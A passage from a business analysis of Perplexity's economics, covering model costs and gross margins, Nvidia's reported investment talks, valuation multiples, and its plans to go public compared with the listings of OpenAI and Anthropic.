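| The same rise, passed on to customers | $106 | $66 | $40 | 38% |
| Half the spending moves to a model at a third of the price | $100 | $40 | $60 | 60% |
| The same move, and customers' prices fall by 20% | $80 | $40 | $40 | 50% |

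A 10% rise in model prices cuts Perplexity's gross profit by 15%, because the extra $6 comes out of the $40 it used to keep. Charging by usage makes it easier to pass the increase on, but customers may then switch to the supplier's own agent, which runs on a model the supplier doesn't have to buy.

Moving half the spending to a cheaper model raises gross profit by 50%, so it matters a great deal to Perplexity's finances whether its GLM orchestrator matches Opus at a third of the cost, as the company claims. The move also halves the damage from a later price rise by the expensive supplier, which now receives only $30. But competition could pass the whole saving to customers, as the last row shows. Any company can download GLM, and if a rival cuts its prices, Perplexity may have to do the same, which would return its gross profit to $40.

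Revenue can triple without increasing gross profit. If Perplexity kept 75% of $250 million in revenue when it mostly sold search, and keeps 25% of $750 million now that it sells an agent, its gross profit is $187.5 million in both cases. Its real margins are probably not that extreme, but they could well have fallen, because an agent uses far more computing per request than a search does.

In February Srinivas told reporters that Perplexity had healthy margins and low capital spending. Computer had not yet been on sale for a month, so he was describing the finances of an answer engine. The finances of a business that mostly sells Computer could be quite different.

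Ehsan cites Perplexity's $750 million agreement with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, as a sign of how much computing the company's growth requires. If the spending were spread evenly over three years, it would be $250 million a year, or a third of August's annualised revenue, in addition to whatever Perplexity pays model makers directly.

Perplexity saves money on finding customers, though this doesn't reduce the cost of the models it uses. In February it had only five people in enterprise sales, and most of its revenue still came from consumers. Executives said that 92% of the Fortune 500 had employees who used Perplexity, many of them through consumer accounts they had opened themselves. The sales team could begin by telling a company that 3,000 of its employees were already using the product without the company's security rules in place.

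### Nvidia's offer

In August The Information reported that Nvidia was discussing investing in Perplexity as part of a multibillion-dollar round that would value the company at more than $30 billion. Investors had valued it at $20 billion about a year earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Could Double Down on Perplexity. AI Startup Seeks $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* (2026).

Nvidia, already a shareholder, had first considered licensing Perplexity's technology and hiring some of its staff. Neither company has confirmed the talks, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia In Talks To Invest In Perplexity At $30 Billion+ Valuation* (2026). The licensing and hiring deal would have brought in cash, but Perplexity might have lost some of the engineers who build the orchestration that Srinivas calls the product. An equity investment would let Perplexity raise cash and keep those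 engineers.

Perplexity's valuation rose, but investors would pay less for each dollar of its revenue. In September 2025, $20 billion was about 100 times the company's annualised revenue. In August, $30 billion was about 40 times, and at November's revenue it would be 30 times. This is normal for a fast-growing company, because investors pay in advance for revenue they expect, and the multiple falls as that revenue arrives.

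Forty times annualised revenue is still a high price. *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), compares it with 34 times for OpenAI and 20.5 for Anthropic, and notes that Perplexity's dependence on suppliers who are also rivals puts pressure on its costs. If Perplexity kept 40% of its revenue as gross profit, as in the invented example, investors would be paying 100 times its annualised gross profit; if it kept 60%, they would be paying 67 times. If investors in 2028 would pay only ten times revenue, Perplexity would need $3 billion in annual revenue to be worth $30 billion.

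Nvidia also has reasons to pay more than another investor would. Perplexity is one of its customers, and running agents takes a lot of chips, so some of the money may come back to Nvidia as sales. Ehsan calls the arrangement circular and quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying "Compute is revenue". Perplexity could also help Nvidia's Nemotron models succeed by offering them to paying users. A $30 billion valuation from Nvidia is therefore weaker evidence of what Perplexity is worth than the same valuation from an investor that has nothing to sell to Perplexity.

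The round had probably not closed by early October. Pritchard (2026), in *Perplexity Valuation 2026*, found that most of the valuations circulating still came from a single round in 2025. Free Press Journal also lists a round in January 2026 at about $23 billion. The Information reported an increase of more than 50% on the last valuation, but a rise from $23 billion to $30 billion is only about 30%, so its reporters either didn't know of the January round or didn't count it.

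### Plans for a listing

Perplexity has long planned to go public in 2028. In June, when OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing their own listings, Srinivas told CNBC that the plan did not depend on how theirs went. The company described 2028 as the earliest date it had in mind, according to The Straits Times' *Perplexity plans 2028 IPO regardless of Anthropic or OpenAI listings, CNBC reports* (2026).

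*Srinivas* (Dobler, 2026), an article on the German site Dr. Web, reports that by 17 November Perplexity's chief executive thought a listing was possible as early as 2027. News of the $1 billion in revenue appeared the same day. In February, one of his colleagues had warned reporters that "a lot of IPO talk is hype".

Two days later Anthropic went public, and it ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was 58 times the valuation Perplexity had been discussing. In June investors had valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion and OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Why is one AI startup in no rush*.

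Srinivas said in June that the two labs deserved such prices because "they are on the frontier", according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity CEO Cheers OpenAI/Anthropic Listings, Plans 2028 IPO*. He added that six months without an advance in their models would be a problem for them. These remarks are in some tension with his view that a model is only a tool, because he attributed the labs' value to the quality of their models. If a tool maker is worth a great deal, it must be capturing a large share of the value its tools create.

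The labs also spend far more than Perplexity, which avoids most of this expense by letting other companies train the frontier models. PYMNTS put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $20 billion and its expected loss for the year at $14 billion. That loss would be more than 15 times the total Perplexity had ever raised, which Dina estimated at about $900 million.

A company that can lose $14 billion in a year can afford to sell an agent for less than it costs to run. Perplexity would have to match that price while paying suppliers for its models, and it could not do that for long on $900 million. A stock market listing would give Perplexity more money, and would require it to publish its cost of revenue, so investors could calculate its gross margin.
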